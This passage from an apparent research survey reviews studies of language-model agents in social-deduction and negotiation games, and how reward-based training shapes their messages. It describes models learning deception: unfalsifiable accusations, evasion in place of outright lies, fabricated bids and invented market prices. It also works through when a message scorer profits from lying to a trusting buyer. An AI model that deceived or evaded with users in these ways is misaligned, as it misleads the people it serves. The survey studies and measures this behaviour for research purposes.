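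Jiang and colleagues report that training failed easily without these safeguards. In a game that one side must win, even nonsense gets rewarded when the other side plays worse. They don't report removing the safeguards one at a time, so we can't tell whether imitation alone makes the difference. The GPT-5 check also means that they trained the model on more than the game's outcome.

### What the model learned to say

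He, Li and colleagues found that their model learned to coordinate when it played on the majority side, such as the villagers in Werewolf. The share of its speeches that called for a vote against a named player rose from 8% after imitation to 32% after 180 updates. Seers reported their checks in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. The villagers all voted for the same Werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and they won 36 of those.

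Much of this coordination was copying. In one game, the Seer says it seems suspicious that Kathleen and Laura are pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeat the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who refers to herself by name. All four then vote out Kathleen, who is a Werewolf. Across the test games, near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% after imitation to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 24% after 240. Ratings of how believable the players were fell and then recovered over the same period.

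Copying works because it shows teammates how the speaker will vote. It would be less useful with people, who might suspect that five players giving identical speeches were conspiring or that the program was broken. Hidden players also copied their opponents' speeches to blend in.

After 240 updates, the speeches had become formulaic in another way. In the training games, the share of speeches that reused a template from a different deal, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, had doubled from 9% to 18%. In the unseen games, the model began to forget how to play its hidden roles. Spies in Resistance, who win by making missions fail, sabotaged 98% of their missions after 180 updates but only 60% after 240. One Chameleon, who had to guess a secret word, talked about needing to eat some cheese and then guessed its own clue.

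The hidden side also shifted its deception towards claims that the record of the game can't disprove. Accusations against players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% of speeches after imitation to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Over the same stages, statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with all 16 that they checked in these two categories.

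These deceptive skills depended on the listener. Against Gemma-3-27B, the opponent used in training, the hidden side's win rate rose from 52% after imitation to 74% after 180 updates. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training, its win rate was 37.5% at both points. The majority side improved by about 16 points against both opponents. Unlike a shared voting plan, which is useful against any opponent, a deception has to suit the particular players it is meant to fool.

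He, Li and colleagues then tested the model outside games, using AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. GPT-6 Luna played the customer and judged the answers.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partly lies, by hiding or evading | States a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitation | 26% | 27% | 47% |
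| After 180 updates | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After 240 updates | 24% | 45% | 31% |

After reinforcement learning on games, the model told fewer outright falsehoods in these conversations, but it evaded more instead and was no more truthful than after imitation. Its behavior shifted in a similar way in the games, although the experiment doesn't establish that the same habit caused both changes.

### Trained speakers and selectors

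None of these experiments compares a trained speaker with a selector on equal terms. The test of the Refiner comes closest, because its opponents included the Werewolf selector built by Xu and colleagues. In the mixed matches, the selector won 36.7% of its games and ReAct with the Refiner won 39.7%. That difference is roughly one standard error, given about 580 appearances per agent.

The order reversed in games with people. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents from the pool. An agent labelled "LSA", apparently the same selector, won 39.0% of its games, and ReAct with the Refiner won 28.8%. Each agent appeared only about 80 times, so this gap could also be due to chance.

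The comparison would be unfair even with larger samples, because the selector chooses votes and night actions as well as statements, while the Refiner changes only the wording. The two methods also learned from different games and different rewards. A fair test would give both the same language model, training budget and voting rule.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues already had most of what such a test needs. An agent could sample eight rewrites from the untrained Refiner, score them with the Measurer and send the best one. Comparing its results with the trained Refiner's would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to write better messages and how much from having a good scorer. The agent would have to guess the next player's role, which the Measurer was given as input during training, and generate and score eight messages every time it spoke.

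## Tests of whether the messages change what listeners do

An agent may win more often because its messages persuade people, or because it plans, votes and moves better, and its win rate can't show which. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in agents that invent their own signals. It defines an agent as showing positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it will do. A listener shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than it would with no message.

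In one experiment, agents sent messages that were related to their own next actions but did not change what the other agent did. Two neural networks played many rounds of a game. In each round, both saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged one symbol each without penalty, and then chose an action simultaneously. With two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action reached 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. Mutual information is zero when the symbol gives no information about the action. An observer who looked only at the messages would have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

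The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the listener. Listeners could learn nothing from these random symbols, yet the symbols the senders had chosen still predicted the senders' own actions just as well. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol, so information about the action leaked into the symbol. With separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.03.

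Counts of what agents say, such as He, Li and colleagues' labels for Werewolf speeches, therefore measure signalling only. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose changing the message while holding the situation fixed. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is the mutual information between the message and the listener's action in that situation:

CIC = Σ_m p(m) · Σ_a p(a | m) · log(p(a | m)/p(a)).

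Here p(m) is the chance that the speaker sends m, p(a | m) is the chance that the listener then does a, and p(a) is the average of that chance over all messages. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to send either of two messages, and a listener has a 90% chance of voting for player 1 after one and a 10% chance after the other. The influence is 0.37. If the listener's chance of voting for player 1 is the same after both messages, the influence is zero.

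A test has to measure a message's effect on the listener's actions in each position before averaging over positions. A listener might respond to the same warning by attacking in half of all positions and retreating in the other half. Its actions would seem unrelated to the warning if they were averaged first.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out that positive listening is also a weak test. A listener passes if a single message changes its behaviour, even if it responds to all the others in the same way.

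### Switching the talk off

The simplest test is to remove the messages. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. When the agents could exchange messages, Llama's penalties fell in Arabic and in most English versions but rose in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages.

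Such a test, like the Werewolf test in which silence cut the village's win rate from 30% to 6%, shows that conversation matters but not which messages matter or why. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a study of agents that exchange internal states instead of text, found that similar overall effects can result from components with opposite effects.

Lowe and colleagues also warn that agents trained with messages may do worse when muted even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input. They recommend training one set of agents with messages and another without.

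### Did Cicero win by talking?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes two experiments on whether messages change what listeners do. One varied Cicero's messages in games without people, and the other recorded how people and Cicero influenced each other.

The researchers ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, but only three randomly chosen copies could send messages. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from earlier games, each between the same two countries in the same year. These looked like Diplomacy conversation but were unrelated to the current position.

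After 14 rounds of moves, the researchers counted supply centres. The copies limited to messages about game actions did best, but their estimated advantage over those sending random messages was 0.2 centres, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

This comparison isolates the effect of the messages well because all the copies used the same planner, but it doesn't prove that the messages were useless. Seven players share 34 centres, so a gain of 0.9 centres would be almost a fifth of an average player's holdings. Copies of Cicero may also be unusually hard to influence, since they discount any message that the sender would not benefit from acting on.

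The other experiment had 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people came from Diplomacy forums and knew they would face a computer, but not which players it controlled. They had ten minutes to negotiate before each round of moves. By the end, they could usually tell which players were Cicero.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so if all players were equally good, it would win about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. Whichever country it played, Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

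### Measuring persuasion and broken promises

To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players intended before anyone spoke. People entered their planned orders at the start of each turn, and Cicero's came from its planner. To extract proposals from ordinary English, annotators marked up 8,878 passages from Diplomacy messages using abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what to whom. About half the passages contained no game action. A language model trained on these annotations then converted new messages into the same notation.

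A suggestion counts as persuasive if the listener's final orders include the suggested move and its original plan did not. For example, England persuades Germany if it suggests a move to Sweden and Germany goes there after planning to enter the North Sea. A player breaks a commitment if it promises or agrees to make a move and then doesn't.

| Speaker and listener | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
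|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people's suggestions persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero's did. The 8% rate implies roughly 180 suggestions from people and 560 from Cicero, so the difference in persuasion is about three standard errors, though suggestions within one game aren't independent. Cicero was also hard to persuade, whether the suggestion came from a person or from another Cicero agent.

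Cicero wins most games but persuades people less often than they persuade each other, so its success probably comes more from its moves than from its messages. But the lower persuasion rate may not mean that its messages were worse. People who suspected that they were talking to a program may have discounted good suggestions. Cicero also tends to propose moves that the listener is already fairly likely to make. If the listener had planned the move anyway, the message does not count as persuasion under this measure, even if it made coordination more reliable.

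The measure also lacks a comparison with what would have happened without the message. Germany might have chosen Sweden anyway after another look at the board. The software makes mistakes too. When the researchers checked about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases the software identified as persuasion were correct (its precision), and it found 72% of the true cases (its recall).

Broken commitments were harder to detect, and the software's precision was 51% and its recall 71%. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages in which experts saw no broken commitment. It flagged 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, and false flags at that rate would account for a large part of these, so the true rate may be lower.

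People also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each one they received as true or a lie. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero seemed to break its commitments less often. Their suspicions were not very accurate. People told each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five. They would have caught about three by suspecting 7.1% of messages at random.

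The paper reports that 3.7% of people's messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. Both figures are shares of all the messages people sent, most of which went to Cicero. People lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people, so they lied to Cicero at between two and three times the rate, rather than the roughly six times implied by the reported figures.

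These games did not vary Cicero's messages, so they can't show how often it would have won with worse ones. The researchers planned five to ten more games in which Cicero could send people only information about game actions. With a win rate near 83%, even ten games would give a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so they could reveal only a very large effect.

### What the listener stands to lose

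Cicero's value function can also estimate how a proposal would affect the player who receives it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in CTRL-D, a method for flagging offers that are too good to be true. Several of the researchers also ran the games with people.

A proposal from player j to player i has two parts, the action âᵢ that j wants from i and the action âⱼ that j promises in return. Let aᵢ be what i would otherwise do, which CTRL-D samples from Cicero's policy, and aⱼ what j might do instead of keeping the promise. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the players' expected results, CTRL-D calculates three numbers:

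- **Bait:** uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), what the listener gains by accepting if the speaker keeps the promise.
- **Switch:** uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), what the listener loses if the speaker breaks it.
- **Edge:** uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), what the speaker gains from the listener's compliance while breaking it.

Suppose France asks Germany to send its army from Munich to Silesia, and promises to move its own army from Burgundy to Belgium. France could instead move that army into Munich. The values below are invented.

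| Germany's army | France's army | Germany's expected score | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Silesia | Goes to Belgium, as promised | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Goes to Silesia | Attacks Munich | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Stays in Munich | Goes to Belgium, as promised | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stays in Munich | Attacks Munich | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, the switch is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09 and the edge is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Germany but dangerous to accept, and France would gain by betraying Germany. If France had no army near Munich, the switch and edge would be close to zero.

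The edge is closely related to the score Cicero gives its draft messages, because both hold the speaker's move fixed and measure the value of the change in the listener's move. The bait and the switch also account for the listener's interests, which Cicero's score leaves out.

CTRL-D feeds the three numbers and a vector representing the message's text into a small neural network, a classifier that flags suspect messages. The researchers trained and tested it on human games in which players had marked their own lies. The test set had 1,000 messages, including 80 lies.

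| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 96% | 30% |
| Earlier neural network using text and players' relative strength | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 10% | 55% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 76% to 99%. Llama flagged almost half of all messages, and its precision was hardly higher than the 8% expected from flagging at random.

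Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could extract. A false claim of friendship, for example, contains no moves to evaluate. Because the three numbers measure a speaker's temptation to deceive, CTRL-D also flagged one truthful message, from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on Meta's larger collection of games. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those deceptive after comparing the senders' promises with their orders. The researchers did not test the same network without the three numbers, so it isn't clear how much the numbers add to the text. They did not use CTRL-D in live games either. CTRL-D estimates how much a listener would lose by believing a message, but it does not show whether the listener believed it or would have heeded a warning.

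### Changing the message and keeping the history

Language-model listeners allow a more direct test, because researchers can show the same listener the same history with a different message. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports such a test on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds. In each round, each agent chose A or B. Pairs who both chose A always did better than pairs who both chose B.

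In half the matches, each player sent one sentence before choosing. This reduced switching, the share of choices that differed from the same player's previous one, from 63.8% to 18.9%. Much of the reduction came from Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages, even in a game where A was the better choice whatever the other player did. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points respectively, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

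To find out what in the messages had this effect, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from the matches with messages and changed only the current message. They then read off the model's probability of choosing A. If this is p in one round and p′ in the next, the expected rate of switching is

E = p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

The squared term measures how far the model's preference moves between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it is within each round. If p is 0.9 in both rounds, E is 0.18, all from indecision. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, E is 0.82, and 0.64 of that comes from the change in preference.

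The replacement texts separate the content of a message from its apparent source. The irrelevant text stated facts such as "the sky is blue". The figures show how many percentage points each version reduced expected switching by, compared with deleting the message. Negative figures mean more switching.

| Message before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
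| Model's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the model's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Model's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The evidence of listening is clearest for Qwen. The partner's real message steadied it more than irrelevant text did, and the same words had much less effect when they appeared to be Qwen's own. Falcon was steadier with the real message than with none, but text about the sky steadied it just as much.

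Compared with irrelevant text from the same apparent source, real messages reduced switching in all four models, by 21 points in Qwen, 10 in Granite, 6 in Gemma and 5 in Falcon. Used alone, this comparison would overstate how much the models responded to the content of real messages. In Granite and Gemma, the real messages had almost no effect, and the whole difference came from the disruption caused by irrelevant remarks about the sky.

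Qwen responded almost equally to its partner's real message and to its own message shown under the partner's name. It may have reacted to the kind of thing partners say, without using information about what this partner planned. The two players may also have written nearly the same sentence, in which case the swap changed very little.

A further test shows that messages can strongly affect listeners even when the average effect is near zero. Lorè and colleagues varied both the partner's last choice and the current message, which promised to pursue either mutual benefit or the sender's own highest score. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner had chosen A and lowered it by 24 points after B. The message's effect depended on the partner's last choice in all four models, though only weakly in Qwen.

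Replaying fixed histories measures only the immediate effect of the latest message. Messages cut Granite's switching by 74 points in real play, but deleting the latest message from the replayed histories made almost no difference. Those histories already contained earlier messages and the steadier choices that went with them. To measure effects that build up over several rounds, researchers have to let the game continue after changing a message.

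Lorè and colleagues did continue play in another experiment, but they altered the model's internal activity instead of the message. They removed a component of the activity that differed between cooperative and selfish messages. Removing it in one layer of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not remove a random component for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to what the messages meant.

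Steadiness is also a limited measure of influence, because an agent can be perfectly steady by always ignoring its partner's requests or by always granting them.

### Sending a rejected draft

None of these tests shows whether a scorer picks better messages than the ones it rejects.

| Test | What the researchers varied | Who listened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on or off | Whether any messages arrived | Language models | Which messages mattered |
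| Real or random messages | Everything the talking copies said | Copies of Cicero | Whether people would respond |
| Plans before and after talks | Nothing | People and Cicero | Whether plans would have changed anyway |
| CTRL-D | Hypothetical moves | Nobody | Whether listeners follow the proposal |
| Replaced messages | The latest message | Small language models | Effects over a whole game |

An agent that selects its messages makes a better test possible because it has already written the alternatives. Lowe and colleagues suggest measuring influence in complex games by sampling a few messages from the speaker and observing how the listener's behaviour changes. The candidate set is such a sample. The test would have five steps:

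1. Save the game after the agent has written and scored its drafts, but before it sends one.
2. Continue many times from that point with the chosen draft, and equally often with a rejected one.
3. Keep the agent's own next vote or orders the same in both versions, so that only the message differs.
4. Compare what the listeners do next, and then who wins.
5. Repeat this in many situations, and check whether larger gaps in score go with larger differences in the listeners' actions.

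Each draft has to be replayed more than once because language models don't always respond the same way to the same text. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days of Werewolf from saved positions with DeepSeek models as players. Even when they changed no messages, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. So comparing one replay of each draft would show many changed votes even if the messages had no effect.

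Li and colleagues also rewrote one player's speeches in simpler, richer, blunter or friendlier language while trying to preserve the meaning. None of the effects on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Listeners' trust in the speaker barely changed, with confidence intervals within 0.03 points on a 10-point scale. With listeners like these, a scorer would gain little by choosing among paraphrases, so the drafts need to differ in content.

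Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) ran the closest existing experiment and report it in *MafiaScope*, a paper describing software for a game much like Werewolf. At each of 11 voting decisions, they replaced a player's statement with each of 19 sampled alternatives and let the game continue. In one case the village lost after the original statement but won after three of the alternatives. They continued the game only once from each version, so the difference could be due to luck. A village with a 15% chance of winning whatever the player said would win three of 20 games on average. The alternatives could also change the speaker's own vote, so a different outcome might not come from persuading the listeners.

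The test should measure what listeners do, because their reports may differ from their actions. Duffy and colleagues replayed one Diplomacy position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and specified how Turkey should try to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies improved listeners' reported relationships with Turkey far more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did. The experiment covered a single round of negotiation and recorded changes in declared allegiance, so it doesn't show whether the listeners would have stopped attacking.

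Comparing actions also takes less data than comparing wins. Researchers would need about 350 independent votes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of votes for the player the agent accuses. One replay of seven-player Werewolf can supply several votes, though they aren't independent because the listeners hear the same discussion.

The best baseline for the agent's chosen message depends on what the test is meant to measure. Comparing it with the lowest-scoring draft shows whether the scorer can recognise a bad message. Comparing it with a random draft shows how much selection helps, since the agent would send a random draft if it had no scorer. Comparing it with sending nothing shows how much speaking helps at all.

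Researchers can't replay the same moment with a person, so tests with people would have to randomise which message the agent sends. In live games, the agent could send either its chosen draft or a random one, and researchers could compare the average response over many situations. Some agents already randomise. Cicero does so among the drafts that survive its value filter, and the Werewolf selector does so among all three of its drafts. If researchers kept the unsent drafts, they could use old games as experiments by weighting each message by the inverse of the probability that the agent would send it, so a draft with a 10% chance of being sent would count ten times.

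Cicero's records would not show how listeners respond to the drafts that its filter drops. Experts modestly preferred selected drafts to rejected ones, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not send both versions and compare the moves that followed. Xu and colleagues did not report such a comparison for Werewolf statements either.

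## Whether scoring messages by results produces lies

If a scorer does find the messages that move listeners, some of those messages may be false. A scorer that predicts results gives message m the score

score(m) = Σ_a P(a | m) · u(a),

where P(a | m) is the chance that the listener does a after hearing m, and u(a) is the speaker's expected result. Truth appears nowhere in this formula, so it can affect the score only by changing what listeners do.

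Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle with a repaired frame, and the buyer asks whether it has ever been damaged. A sale is worth 100 points and no sale is worth nothing. The agent has two drafts, and all the numbers are invented:

- "The frame was repaired last year." The buyer then buys with 60% probability, so the draft scores 60.
- "It has never been damaged." The buyer buys with 90% probability if they believe this and 20% if they don't. If they believe it with probability p, the draft scores 20 + 70p.

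The agent lies when the buyer is fully trusting, because the lie is then worth 90, but tells the truth when the buyer believes such claims half the time, because the lie is then worth only 55. The choice switches at p = 57%, where p is the probability that the buyer believes the claim.

Repeated dealings can also change the choice. Suppose the trusting buyer will consider n more purchases, and the agent will describe those items truthfully. If the buyer discovers the lie, they stop believing the agent, and each later sale is worth 20 points instead of 60. If the probability of discovery is d, the lie gains 30 points now and loses an expected 40 · d · n points later. At d = 25%, the lie gains points overall with fewer than three later purchases, breaks even with three, and loses points with more. A scorer can learn this only if its training reward includes the later sales. Cicero's value-based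 filter considers only the current turn's moves, and the Werewolf selector's rewards stop when the game ends, so neither accounts for the harm a bad reputation does in the next game.

Designers can instead subtract a penalty from the score of any draft that a checker flags as false. If the checker catches every lie, a penalty just above 30 points is enough. If it catches 24% of lies, as CTRL-D did in Diplomacy, the penalty has to exceed 125 points, even ignoring false alarms. But the agent might write a third draft: "I've ridden it every day without any trouble." This may be true. If it persuades the buyer 80% of the time, it beats the honest answer by 20 points and incurs no penalty, so the agent may evade the question instead of lying.

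Another remedy is to change the rules so that promises are binding. The Diplomacy agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* do this by negotiating joint plans as contracts. Such contracts cover only future moves, however, so they would not stop a seller from describing a bicycle falsely.

### When listeners know the speaker's habits

The buyer's trust was a fixed number in the example, but real listeners adjust it to what speakers do. The standard model of this comes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message, which does not itself affect either side's payoff. A receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)² and the sender's is −(y − x − b)², so the sender's ideal action is always higher than the receiver's by b, the bias.

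If the receiver took messages at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to every number. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then have to exaggerate more. So exact reports can't be an equilibrium, but vague ones can. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender says "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the receiver chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At x = 0.25 the sender would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". If the bias is 0.25 or more, messages carry no information. In these equilibria the receiver knows what each message means, so the sender can withhold information but can't mislead the receiver on average.

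Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the sender with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that works much like a message scorer. It keeps a score for each combination of state and message, with 21 states and 21 messages in the simulations. After sending a message, it moves the score for that message in that state towards the reward it received. The probability of choosing a message rises exponentially with its score, but the algorithm occasionally sends one at random.

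When both sides wanted the same action, the algorithm's messages became informative even if they were meaningless at first. In each of 1,000 runs that began this way, communication achieved at least 98% of its possible benefit.

Calvano and colleagues prove that the algorithm never settles on a fixed strategy when the sender's bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states. Any strategy it settled on would have to be close to an equilibrium, but its learning pushes it away from every equilibrium. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. The algorithm sent the same message for all states above a cutoff. Below the cutoff, its messages identified the state almost exactly, but their meanings kept changing.

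Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.20. The algorithm earns most when the receiver chooses 0.30, so it learns to send the message that has so far meant 0.30. That message now comes from two states, and the receiver starts to read it as about 0.25. This is too low when the state is 0.30, so the algorithm switches to a higher message for that state. As it does the same for other states, the lowest message falls out of use, and the receiver treats it as uninformative and answers with the average, 0.5. The algorithm then starts using that message for states near the middle, and the shifting continues. Only a few neighbouring states share a message at any moment, so a receiver who knows the current code can still decode it well. In the simulations, both sides did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The proof covers only the failure to settle, and the evidence that the cycles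 are informative comes from the simulations.

The result depends on a receiver who knows the algorithm's policy at every step or, in an extension, learns faster than the algorithm. The receiver also doesn't try to teach the algorithm by punishing exaggeration. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would learn less, and that the messages might become more and more extreme or lose all meaning.

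A person who hears a few speeches from a stranger in Werewolf is closer to the slow receiver. Agents' habits stop changing once training ends, which should make them easier to understand, but people would still need many games to learn those habits. Until then, an agent that scores messages by their results can benefit from people's trust.

### Bidders who learned from one contest

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knows its true abilities, costs and limits, while the client sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o plays the client. It also counts deceptive claims, and for that task it has access to the private profiles. After a contest, the bidder reviews the transcript and rewrites its own instructions once. It therefore learns from results without a trained scorer or any change to the model's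 weights.

The table averages the results for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Bidder's instructions | Contracts won | Contests with any deception | Turns with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 88% | 48% |
| Original, with permission to deceive | 7% | 94% | 67% |
| Rewritten by the bidder, without that permission | 37% | 94% | 63% |

The bidders' abilities stayed the same, so they won more contracts because of what they said. Ying and colleagues conclude that the bidders learned to win by refining their fabrications. In the middle row, bidders with permission to deceive did so at least as much and still lost nearly every time, so the amount of deception can't explain the wins. The rewritten instructions may have produced more convincing lies, or better sales pitches that also contained lies.

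Bidders told to learn honest strategies could also win, and Gemini won every contract under this guidance. Gemini and Kimi K2 then deceived in a smaller share of their turns than bidders without the guidance, but they made more deceptive claims per contest, averaging 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7. Ying and colleagues treat the higher count as a sign of rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore lacks a clearly honest competitor.

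They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace, but a single rewrite can't establish that. Their evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better comes from nine further scenarios. In these, Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every contract with strategies they had developed under instructions to deceive, while Qwen3-Max won 67% with its honesty-guided strategy.

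The set-up favours lying in the same way as the sale to a trusting buyer. The client can't check any claim, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation. It does show that current models readily make false claims in such conditions, since they deceived the client in most contests before learning anything from the results.

### Invented prices

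Rewarding results can also preserve a falsehood that came from somewhere else. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a method called SocialRL. One of the six tasks was haggling over Craigslist items, where the buyer's reward was the amount it saved off the list price, divided by the gap between the list price and its target price. The model first imitated example negotiations and then trained with PPO on this reward alone.

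The untrained buyer was too honest to bargain well. It disclosed its target price in 52.7% of its messages and opened below that price in only 3% of games. In one negotiation over a $275 item, it opened at its target of $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused a counter-offer of $250 and bought the item for $190.

Keeping a target price private is ordinary bargaining, but the trained buyers also made things up. After imitation, 29.6% of messages referred to market prices or comparable items, up from 3.7%. The environment contained no such information. Hua and colleagues say the model fabricated some of these claims, and they list this as a limitation.

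The increase came before any training on results, so the reward did not cause it. PPO then shifted the buyer's language towards commitments such as "final offer", which reached 13.3% of messages. The reward did not discourage invented prices, and a simulated seller that couldn't look up market prices had little basis for challenging them. The study doesn't show whether these claims led to better deals, because it did not compare negotiations with and without them.

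### Evasion instead of false statements

Outright lies may be rare among the messages a language model writes. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with four to eight players, all played by Llama 3.2. Gemini sorted the deceptive statements into three kinds:

- **Equivocation**, or vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, made up 91.2%.
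- **Falsification**, such as a false alibi, made up 2.2%.
- **Concealment**, or leaving out a relevant fact, made up 0.7%.

The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to interpret. None of the three kinds reliably predicted who won. Equivocation rose with the number of players ejected, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. Games with more ejections also have more meetings and therefore more talk, which could produce the same pattern.

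Gemini's labels matched human labels 86% of the time in a sample of 50 statements, while two people agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers also report these categories for crewmates, who have no crime to hide, so some of the "equivocation" may be ordinary vagueness.

These agents followed prompts and weren't trained on results, so they resemble a generator without a scorer. If 2% of such a generator's drafts were outright lies, an agent that chose among three drafts could lie at most 6% of the time, but it would have plenty of evasive drafts to choose from. Training the model itself removes that limit. Even so, the model that He, Li and colleagues trained on social games told fewer falsehoods and evaded more in test conversations about bad news.

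### Penalising false beliefs

To discourage evasion as well as lying, a penalty has to depend on what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose such a measure, called belief misalignment. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after a conversation:

(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the speaker's messages.

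For example, a house is small and has no garage. The buyer starts out 50% sure that it is large and 50% sure that it has a garage, so their beliefs are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 away from the truth. After two messages from the seller, they are 90% sure of one and 70% sure of the other, so the distance is 1.6. The distance has grown by 0.6, and belief misalignment is 0.6/2 = 0.3. It would be the same whether the seller lied or only hinted. The researchers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

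Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with a count of false statements, so people seem to judge deception partly by its effect.

The dialogues came from four tasks: persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and dividing items in the game from *Deal or No Deal?*. Language models deceived in about 26% of their turns without being instructed to. Training models to follow instructions lowered belief misalignment in some tasks and raised it in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in nutrition advice but rose from 0.37 to 0.49 in the house task, where a misleading answer can help the seller. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task.

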